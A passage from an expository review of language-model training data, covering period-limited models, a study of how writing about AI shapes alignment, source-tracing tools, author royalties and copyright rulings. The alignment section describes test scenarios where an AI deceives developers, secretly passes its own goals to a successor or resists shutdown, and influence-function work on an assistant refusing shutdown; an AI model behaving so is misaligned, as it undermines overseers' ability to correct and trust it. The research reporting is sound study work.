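The 0.9% in the last column is only about nine events, but it is weak reassurance because most of these models recall little even about their own period. They may have learned from later text without the test detecting it. Talkie's base model, for example, recalled few events of any date, but after post-training it recalled far more from both its own period and later.

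Post-training can also add modern habits. To avoid ordinary chatbot conversations, Levine and colleagues made their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing. But they then used Claude to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists familiar from websites.

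Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this with a rule for TypewriterLM. Every answer in its post-training data could use only words from a passage published before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Software discarded any answer that broke the rule. The rule covers only vocabulary, and a modern model still helped write or select some of the examples. The makers of GPT-1900 had used answers that modern models wrote freely. In a comparison of answers to 376 requests, the better version of TypewriterLM beat GPT-1900 in 46.5% of cases, so the restriction seems to have done little harm to the quality of its answers.

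There is much less evidence about outlook than about knowledge. A team in Zurich has trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion parameters and training-data cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Göttlich and colleagues write that such models reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgments of their period more reliably than prompted modern models do, but they give no measurements to support this. They also relay a warning that the archives are uneven, because some countries and social groups left far more printed text than others, and libraries have scanned only part of it. A model trained on such text therefore has the outlook of the people whose writing was printed.

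The most specific report is *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), which trained small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words that came into use after 1918 than on words of the period. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. The largest model also kept the old spelling when continuing an old text, which modern models did only in part, and it reproduced the prejudices of its sources, including antisemitic statements.

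Text from after the cutoff date leaked into even this corpus. Kocur found that it contained translations of Proust from the late 1930s, because the library had classified them by the wrong date. A few such volumes hardly affect a model's vocabulary. Luo and colleagues point out that leaked attitudes would be harder to find than leaked facts, because attitudes have no date to check.

### What models learn from writing about AI

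Corpora also contain much writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. An assistant is told that it is an AI, so it could learn from these texts how an AI is expected to behave. Some of them could teach it to be misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

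Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by pretraining four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, and only the text about AI differed:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the team removed most documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with repeats of others.
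- A third model learned from the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a serious choice and behaves badly.
- A fourth received the same amount of text in which the AI behaves well.

The machine-written documents took many forms, including news reports, lecture transcripts and science fiction. To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on articles and textbooks about AI safety, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers asked for or secretly pass on its own. The machine-written documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios but not those in the textbook scenarios, so the textbook scenarios tested whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations.

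| Base model | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Added good examples | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to new scenarios. Removing text about AI helped less, perhaps because the filtered model had hardly ever encountered such a choice. The evidence that negative portrayals do harm is weaker. Adding many more of them raised the rate only from 45% to 51% in the article scenarios and not at all in the textbook ones. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so both figures may reflect a small model's confusion as much as its tendencies. The filtered model's lower rates are better evidence, though the filter removed much else besides frightening stories.

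All four models then had the same post-training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. This 25-point difference is the study's strongest result. After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples also made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training.

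Adding the good examples only at the very end of base training, with about a tenth as many tokens, gave a result within two percentage points of adding them throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. But this also makes the method look more like early post-training than a change in the general culture of the corpus. Besides portraying AI kindly, the documents described situations close to the test, with an average of about 2,800 documents per article scenario, and explained why the AI had rejected the other option. The textbook scenarios rule out simple memorisation of answers, but they have the same format and similar subjects as the article scenarios.

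The study also gives little evidence of how a model would behave on real tasks. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over hours of work, and models of this size cannot do such work. Post-training used safety examples aimed mostly at misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and left out several methods that leading companies now use. More suitable training might have closed the gap between the models. The team could afford only one run of each model, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

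Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points. The model that received them throughout training dropped 11 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 11 on one of school science. The researchers think random variation between runs could account for part of this. They also found that the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

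## How an output can be traced to its sources

Tice and colleagues knew which documents had changed their model's choices because they had added the documents themselves. A reader who wants to trace a striking sentence in a chatbot's answer has to work backwards from that sentence to a training corpus of several trillion tokens. The reader may want to know which training texts share wording with the sentence, or which texts caused the model to write it.

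The texts that match an output's wording can be completely different from the texts that influenced it. Suppose a model ends a piece of advice with "a stitch in time saves nine". The proverb appears on thousands of web pages, and each is a textual match. But deleting any single page from the corpus would leave the model about as likely to write the proverb, so no page has much causal influence by itself. A text can also influence an output without sharing its wording. For example, a model can learn to calculate the slope of a line from a page of computer code, then explain the calculation in sentences that don't appear on that page.

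### Searching a corpus in seconds

Reading trillions of tokens from beginning to end for every query would be far too slow. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that avoids this by sorting the corpus once in advance. Its index, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For a corpus that consists only of "to be or not to be", the list looks like this:

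| Place in the list | Text from that position onwards | Position in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 6 |
| 2 | be or not to be | 2 |
| 3 | not to be | 4 |
| 4 | or not to be | 3 |
| 5 | to be | 5 |
| 6 | to be or not to be | 1 |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. "To be" begins entries 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. The software only has to find the first and last entries that begin with the phrase. To find each one, it looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain that entry, and repeats. With five trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings for each entry.

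The index takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the list. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index filled about 10 terabytes of disk space and took one powerful machine two days to build. Counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. A later version, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), shrinks the index to 0.44 times the size of the text, but takes two to five seconds to retrieve a 3,000-character document.

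The Allen Institute for AI built a public tool on this index. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it compares an OLMo model's answer with all of the model's training data, which for OLMo 2 32B is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

1. It finds the longest runs of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or cutting a word in half.
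2. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long runs with unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's request and the answer, and highlights the runs from the most relevant documents most brightly.

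The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for an average-length answer. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 out of 3 on average, so the tool usually finds something on the right topic, but often not a close match.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool linked them to hobbit fan fiction. Bilbo shouts the same line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction is probably one of many texts that contain it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents the tool finds as causes of the answer or citations for it.

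Exact matching also misses a source after someone rewords it. In code, for instance, every renamed variable interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, for passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source of renamed code far lower than a competing method did.

The tool's biggest limitation is that it needs the complete training data. OpenAI or Anthropic could run a similar tool on their own corpora, but outsiders can only search a substitute, as Aerni and colleagues did with web pages.

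A chatbot can't reliably identify the training documents behind an answer, because an ordinary model's weights contain no record of what it learned from each document. Its reply to "Where did you learn that?" is more generated text, and may name a book that had nothing to do with the answer or one that doesn't exist. Products that search the web before answering can link to the pages they retrieved and put in the prompt, but those links don't show which documents shaped the model during training.

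### Retraining and influence functions

Retraining the model without a document directly tests that document's causal influence, but nobody can do this for every document in a large corpus. If each run took 47 days, as pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model did, testing 3.2 billion documents one after another would take about 400 million years.

Even with unlimited computing power, the test has two weaknesses. Chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of one document. The test also misses the influence of documents that duplicate each other's content. If either of two pages is enough to teach a model a fact, removing only one changes nothing, so the test gives both a score of zero.

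Influence functions estimate the result of retraining from the finished model. They compare gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how the loss on a text would change if each weight increased slightly. If the adjustments that help a model predict the training text would also help it predict the output, the text has a positive influence:

influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(training text)

Here g is a gradient, and H, the Hessian, describes how firmly the rest of the corpus holds each weight in place. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the output's gradient is (2, 1). Training text A has the gradient (1, 3) and text B has (2, 0.5). If we ignore H, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and B scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. Now suppose H is 2 for the first weight and 10 for the second, so the second weight is harder for a single text to move. Dividing each product by the H value for its weight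 gives A a score of 2/2 + 3/10 = 1.3 and B a score of 4/2 + 0.5/10 = 2.05, so B is more influential.

The formula describes the effect of a very small change in how much a text counts, and researchers assume that removing the text completely would have a proportional effect. It also assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, but developers of large models stop before that point. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler. These methods include EK-FAC, TRAK and LoGra, which are discussed below.

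The calculation still takes a lot of compute, because it needs a gradient for every training document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking a whole corpus for one output takes about as much compute as pretraining the model.

### What the first large studies found

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the method to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the texts that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. The most influential texts for a model with 810 million parameters included an article on Israeli politics that happened to contain the words "continue existing". Those for the largest model included a scene from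 a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. The scene has a similar theme to the assistant's answer but shares few words with it, so an index search would probably miss it.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12–52% of the positive influence on an output, but even the highest-ranked texts each had a small effect. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the outputs they studied came from the combined effect of many texts.

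They compared their estimates with the effect of adjusting a finished model slightly towards a text while keeping it close to its original behaviour, rather than with the effect of retraining. Their results are therefore better evidence about what would slightly change an existing model than about what would have happened if a text had never been in the corpus.

Ruis and colleagues used the same method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked a sample of five million pretraining documents to limit the computation. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For arithmetic and algebra questions, the answer almost never appeared there. Those documents instead tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, and for questions about slopes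 they included a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line.

A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others too, which fits the idea that the models had learned a method. But the sample was a small part of the corpus, so more influential documents containing the answers may have been outside it.

### Checks against known sources

Researchers have since tested such estimates more strictly, commonly by retraining models on different parts of a dataset and measuring the correlation between their predicted and actual outputs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports correlations close to 1 after removing 1% of the training data, while older methods stayed below 0.4. MAGIC traces the effect of each text back through every step of training, while the older methods mostly use the finished model. But it needs a separate pass through the whole training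 run for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the computation when there are many outputs.

Other researchers accept less accuracy so that they can study larger models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses and stores the gradient of each training text. With a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million post-training examples, its most accurate setting traced 1,000 outputs in about 14 minutes, after a long one-time preparation. The team also tested the method directly on the much smaller GPT-2, removing 50 examples one at a time from a dataset of 1,024 and retraining repeatedly. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.40, which is well above chance but too low to trust the ranking of individual texts. The team has not tried the method on a full pretraining corpus.

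One reason for poor estimates is that the texts a model has learned best can produce the weakest signals. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents were responsible. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Simple word matching did much better, though the invented names made its task unusually easy.

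The standard loss is part of the problem. If a model gives a token the probability p, the size of that token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p. When the model gives 99% probability to the token that states a fact, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without this factor. Most methods then average over the whole document, so uninformative tokens dilute the effect of the important one. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. They measured these gains on small sets of invented facts, although removing the factor also improved results on an existing benchmark.

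Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for ordinary pretraining in *Under the Influence*. They trained small GPT-2-type models on a full corpus and again on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen fact or grammatical pattern. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences, using only questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

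Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern in "there are few cars". The best result was 30% for reflexives such as "himself", 35% for facts with one corpus, and 26% for facts with Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were related to the question. For example, the list for a fact about Paris and France might include sentences that mention only Paris. Such sentences may have helped the model, but their authors never stated the fact.

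### Borrowed sentences and bias

An index search is the most useful of these tools for a writer who only wants to avoid publishing someone else's sentence. It reliably finds long exact matches in an open corpus, though not paraphrases, and the writer doesn't need to know where the model learned the sentence. The Creativity Index depends on the same kind of search.

Auditing a model for bias is harder, because a stereotype usually comes from many texts. An index can count the documents that mention two things together, as MEMOED did to link foods with cultures, but these counts only show a correlation. Influence functions are meant to identify causes, but a list of ten documents would represent a tiny part of the evidence, and deleting them might not change the model much. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to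 the effects of removing texts or giving them more weight. Removing a whole category of text and retraining a small model, as Tice and colleagues did with writing about AI, gives much firmer evidence.

### Paying authors in proportion to influence

Some researchers, attribution companies and organisations that collect royalties want AI developers to pay authors according to how much their work influences each output:

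author's share = influence of the author's texts / influence of all texts

The argument for this is partly about fairness. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 90% of writers said authors should receive compensation when developers train AI on their books. Proportional payment would also give more to authors whose work a model relies on constantly than to those whose work it hardly uses. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) argues that developers could benefit too, since royalties might persuade authors to allow training without a large upfront fee. Developers' interest would depend heavily on what courts require.

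The first difficulty is that influence is spread thinly across many texts. In a sample of five million texts, the top 1% is 50,000 texts. If these shared half of a one-cent royalty, each would receive a hundred-thousandth of a cent on average. Payments could add up over billions of outputs, but the cost of calculating them would add up too.

The estimates are also too inaccurate to settle who should receive the money. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that using them could lead to unfair compensation. Even with perfect leave-one-out estimates, two authors whose books taught the model the same thing would receive nothing, because removing only one of the books would not change the output.

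The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with such overlaps by averaging what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. The authors of the two books would each receive half. But an owner could divide one book between two companies. If each part were still enough to teach the model the same thing, there would be three equal contributors, and the owner's share would rise from a half to two thirds. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) demonstrates this kind of trick with brand logos and an image generator, and offers a correction. Calculating Shapley values for a whole corpus is harder, and *Content ARCs* (2025) describes causal attribution across billions of items as an unsolved problem.

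Developers could manipulate the payments too. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a tiny model on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg and treated 15 of them as written by authors who were owed money. At first, TRAK assigned these authors 72 cents of every dollar. The team then trained the model further on those 15 books while making it partly forget the other five. The authors' share fell by 62.5% under TRAK and by 16.7% under LoGra, although another language model could match the outputs to the right book more easily than before. The team's explanation, like the one for the fading traces of well-learned facts, is that more training on a book makes its gradients smaller, so the book appears less influential.

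Keating and colleagues argue that a developer could do this through ordinary post-training and plausibly deny any intention to cut payments. Their argument is more convincing for the extra training than for the forgetting, because a developer would seldom have another reason to make a model forget books that cost nothing to use. But extra training alone reduced the authors' share by only 9.1% under TRAK. The strongest version also lowered the model's accuracy in predicting new passages from the authors' books from 68% to 48%, so the developer lost something of value. Still, the independent auditor in the experiment had access to the real model and the complete training data, which no outsider has for the leading commercial models.

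*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a proposal for AI-generated music, bases the form of each creator's contract on how accurately the platform can trace outputs to that creator's work. For today's language models, that principle would favour payments that don't depend on individual outputs, such as a fixed fee for each book in the corpus. A fixed fee would not reflect differences in influence, but the developer would only have to disclose which books the corpus contains, without computing any gradients.

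## Whether a model or its output is legally a copy

Copyright law determines whether developers owe authors anything, and courts are still deciding how it applies to language models. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge training, and a growing number concern outputs. Until November 2025, courts and litigants paid little attention to the trained model, which may itself contain copies of the works it has memorised.

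Whether training, the model itself and its output involve copying are separate legal questions. A developer copies a novel by adding it to a corpus, even if the model memorises none of it. A model may memorise a novel without ever reproducing it for a user, and a product that searches the web can output an article that its model never memorised. The main rulings so far deal with different parts of the problem.

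| Case | Training | Trained model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v Anthropic, California, 2025 | Fair use | No ruling | No ruling |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | No order on training as such | Contains copies of song lyrics | Infringes |
| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | Claim withdrawn | Not an infringing copy | No copyright ruling |
| ANI v OpenAI, Delhi, July 2026 | Fair dealing, in an interim order | No separate ruling | No injunction |
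| Thomson Reuters v Ross, US Third Circuit, September 2026 | Not fair use | No ruling | No ruling |

### Copying for training

In the American lawsuits, developers concede that their training data contain copies of the works but argue that making those copies was fair use. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work was used and the effect on the work's market.

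Two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence in 2025. In Bartz v Anthropic, the judge held that copying books to train language models was fair use. He also found that Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026). Because of the settlement, no higher court will review the ruling on training. The settlement also does not establish whether Claude contains copies of the books. In Kadrey v Meta, the judge also found fair use, but emphasised that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence about the market for their books.

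An American appeal court has since ruled against a developer, Ross Intelligence, whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, add to each opinion. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) reasoned that Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Courts can easily distinguish a chatbot from Ross's system because Ross's system produced no new text. Law360's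 *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider.

The Delhi High Court took a more favourable view of training in July 2026, when Justice Amit Bansal refused the news agency ANI's request for a pre-trial order to stop OpenAI from using its articles. Kishor (2026) reports in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* that Bansal treated training as "fair dealing". Part of his reasoning, Thyagarajan explains in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, was that developing language models would become unviable if it required licences from many sources.

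ANI has appealed, and in September the court asked OpenAI to reply. According to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), the agency argues that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use. Fair dealing covers only purposes listed in a statute, such as private study or criticism, while fair use is open-ended. The objection is serious because the cost of licences is a good reason for a legislature to add an exception, but a weaker reason for a judge to read one into the statute.

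The European Union's exception for text and data mining lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rightholder has opted out. On 3 November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court considered whether the exception covers language models in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, in which a publisher sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's answers about the news. The adviser, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), regards the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but he discusses them anyway. In his view, training reproduces works but neither conflicts with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms rightholders, two conditions that any exception has to meet. His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

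### The argument that the model is a copy

The argument that a trained model contains a copy of a work has three premises:

1. The model's weights encode the work.
2. Someone can obtain the work from the weights.
3. Any stable object from which someone can obtain a work is a copy of it.

If the argument succeeds, a developer without a defence infringes just by making the model, even if no one ever prompts it for the work.

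A model's weights encode some of the works it was trained on and not others. Llama 3.1 70B can write out almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book, so its weights must encode the text. Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. They gave the model openings of various lengths and got new prose each time. The model did name the novel's hero, who was not in the prompt, so it had learned something about the book even though this test could not recover the book's sentences.

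The American legal definition of a copy covers any method of storage, including methods invented later, and the law already treats a film stored as ones and zeros as a copy. A model could therefore qualify even though, as some scholars object, its weights look nothing like a file and nobody can point to the ones that hold a particular book. Another objection is that extraction resembles reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where separate software has to turn traces of what the person saw into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that the model under test writes the text itself, without such software. Their reply works as long as the researcher has also ruled out the prompt as the source of the words.

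**Someone can obtain the work.** The effort required varies enormously. With *Harry Potter*, one short prompt is enough. Other works come out only in fragments, or only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper argue that the model does not store the other 999 outputs in advance, since storing every possible output would mean holding more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. On this view, it seems wrong to treat the one infringing output as stored, because the model also generates it on the spot, from ingredients that could have produced many other things.

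The same paper contains a good reply. The memorised passage might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in 100 million. The passage is then 100,000 times as likely as any other output, which is hard to explain unless the weights encode it. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, might also return the passage on the first attempt. A work can therefore be hard to obtain from a model with one decoding rule and easy to obtain from the same weights with another.

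**Any such object is a copy.** Taken literally, this premise covers too much, because a word processor can produce every novel ever written if the user types it in. American law is narrower and requires the object to hold the work in a form stable enough to last for "more than transitory duration". Model weights are certainly stable. The statute's wording gives little further help because, as Lemley and Cooper show, it contradicts itself. It counts a work as "fixed" in an object only if the author authorised this, so a pirated copy would not be a copy, a problem that courts have ignored.

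Earlier cases support different answers. In 1982, a court held that a video game's recurring sights and sounds were fixed, even though every player produces a different sequence. In 1998, another found that new map files for a game infringed its copyright because they instructed the game to display its own images, even though the files did not contain those images. But a court held in 2011 that a garden changes too much to count as fixed, and two appeal courts have held that keeping a few seconds of data in a buffer does not make a copy. None of these cases involved a permanent object that produces a work only some of the time.

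### How easy extraction has to be

Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. They count a work as memorised only if the probability of the model producing a near-exact copy is high enough to rule out coincidence. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in 2025, reasoning that weights are stored in a tangible medium and so is anything they contain. Lemley and Cooper accept Cooper and Grimmelmann's test for memorisation but expect courts to require more. In their view, a model contains a legal copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The two papers, both co-written by Cooper, agree about how memorisation works but differ over how the law will treat it.

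Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in some of the cases under discussion, including Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. The test he and Cooper predict would usually suit developers better than Cooper and Grimmelmann's rule. But they also conclude, against Meta's interest, that a court would probably find a copy of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B.

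The choice of standard could matter a great deal. Most of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorised under the matched comparison, but much less of it counted as extractable. Even the test for extractability allowed up to 100,000 attempts, far more effort than Lemley and Cooper seem to have in mind.

Under their test, a model could become a copy without any change to its weights, just because researchers found a better way to extract text. They accept this odd consequence. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's rule, the new method would only reveal a copy that was there from the start. That rule seems the more natural reading of the law on storage, since courts have generally rejected the idea that a copy must communicate something to someone; a manuscript in a locked safe, for example, is still a copy. But Lemley and Cooper may well be right about what judges will do, because a judge who sees a model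 produce a book from one short prompt will need much less persuading than one who sees a table of tiny probabilities.

### Munich and London

Two European courts reached opposite results within days of each other in November 2025. In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court agreed and found that both the model and its outputs infringed copyright. It also decided that the German exception for text and data mining does not cover memorisation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by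 ChatGPT*.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its outputs, disclose its revenue from the lyrics and pay damages. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that OpenAI could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI could use a filter to comply with the order on outputs, but not with the order on the model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges recognised that removing text from a trained model is difficult but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

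The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty Images withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It then argued that importing the finished model was unlawful because making the weights there would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument, holding that the weights store none of Getty's works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

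The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because GEMA showed the court lyrics that ChatGPT had produced, while Getty's argument did not depend on memorisation. On appeal, Getty maintains that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025). If that argument succeeds, a developer could be liable for importing a model that has memorised nothing. The judge's statement also covers only Getty's photographs, and researchers have extracted other training images from Stable Diffusion. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing.

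EU law also makes the Munich result easier to reach than it would be in the United States. It gives authors control over temporary as well as permanent reproductions, in any form and in whole or in part, so a German court has less reason to ask whether a work is "fixed". The Munich judges did not refer the question to the EU court, and said the Hungarian case would clarify it. That case may not do so, because although Szpunar discusses the trained model as a separate point under reproduction, he advises the court to leave aside the hypothetical questions about training and reserves the right to refine his views on them later.

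### Defences and remedies

A developer whose model contains a copy may still escape liability. American courts excuse trivial copying, such as when a film briefly shows a whole artwork in the background of a scene. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this rule to memorised text that users cannot in practice extract from a product, which would give developers a reason to build good filters. No court has yet done so, and their paper cites a study in which defendants who relied on the rule usually lost. Memorising only part of a book is not by itself a defence if that part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression.

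Fair use may protect the model for the same reasons that it protects training, at least as long as the model does not output the text it has memorised. But companies sell access to models, whereas they do not usually sell their training data. Commercial use has counted more heavily against defendants since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince.

If these defences fail, a court could order models destroyed. The New York Times has asked for this remedy against all GPT models that incorporate its work. Nobody can reliably carry out the milder remedy, removing only the memorised articles, without risking damage to the rest of the model. Developers of open-weight models would face particular legal risk, because every download would create a new copy. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat these developers more harshly than companies that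 keep their weights private. They would prefer liability to depend only on whether a model's outputs infringe.

### Copies in the output

Courts have more experience deciding whether an output is a copy, because they can compare it with the original as they would compare two books. In the United States, the test is whether the two are substantially similar in the expression that copyright protects. Changing a few words does not avoid infringement, so near-verbatim passages that get past a filter for exact matches may still be unlawful copies. But courts have rejected the claim that every output of a model infringes every work in its training data. Federal judges in New York have allowed claims about particular ChatGPT outputs to continue towards trial.

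An infringing output can come from text the model retrieves as well as from text it has memorised. The part of Szpunar's opinion that matters for Like Company concerns a chatbot that retrieves news articles and bases its answers on them. According to Law360's summary, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, he advised that Google could be liable for infringing answers of this kind. Retrieval also seems to have been important in the Delhi case. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the result a "narrow escape" for OpenAI, and its title implies that the disputed answers came from a search. If so, the ruling offers little guidance on memorised text.

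### Style and the market for imitations

Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, but not its ideas, genre or general style. A model may therefore write a new story with the short sentences, dry humour and unhappy families typical of a living novelist without infringing her copyright. If one author could own a style, later writers would need permission to work in a tradition. An imitation does infringe if it takes enough of the expression itself, such as distinctive characters, a detailed sequence of events or lightly reworded sentences.

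In the GEMA case, the collecting society argued that ChatGPT had violated the original authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The German court dismissed only this part of the claim.

Authors also have another argument, about training. A developer has to copy a novelist's books before its model can learn her style from them, and the effect on her market is one factor in deciding whether that copying is fair use. In its 2025 report, the US Copyright Office accepted that large numbers of competing works could count as harm even if none of them infringes, a theory known as market dilution. Suppose a thriller writer sells 50,000 copies of each book, and 1,000 machine-written thrillers each take ten of those sales. No single imitation would make a noticeable difference, but together they would take a fifth of the writer's sales. Such harm is plausible because fine-tuned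 imitations are cheap to produce and readers preferred them in the blind test by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

Lemley and Cooper answer that dilution "is not the law". They rely on a case in which Sony sued the maker of software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The court treated the software as a legitimate competitor and held that the copying was not unfair just because Sony lost some sales to it. Copyright has also never protected novelists from rivals who read their books and then wrote better ones.

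The Ross ruling complicates that answer because the Third Circuit counted Ross's aim of replacing Westlaw against it, even though its search engine showed users court opinions and none of Thomson Reuters's headnotes. A product can evidently weigh against fair use even when its output contains none of the plaintiff's text. However, Ross aimed to replace one particular product, and law firms did switch to it from Westlaw. A novelist who sues over a general-purpose model would have to show that readers bought imitations instead of her books, and the blind test did not measure whether they did.
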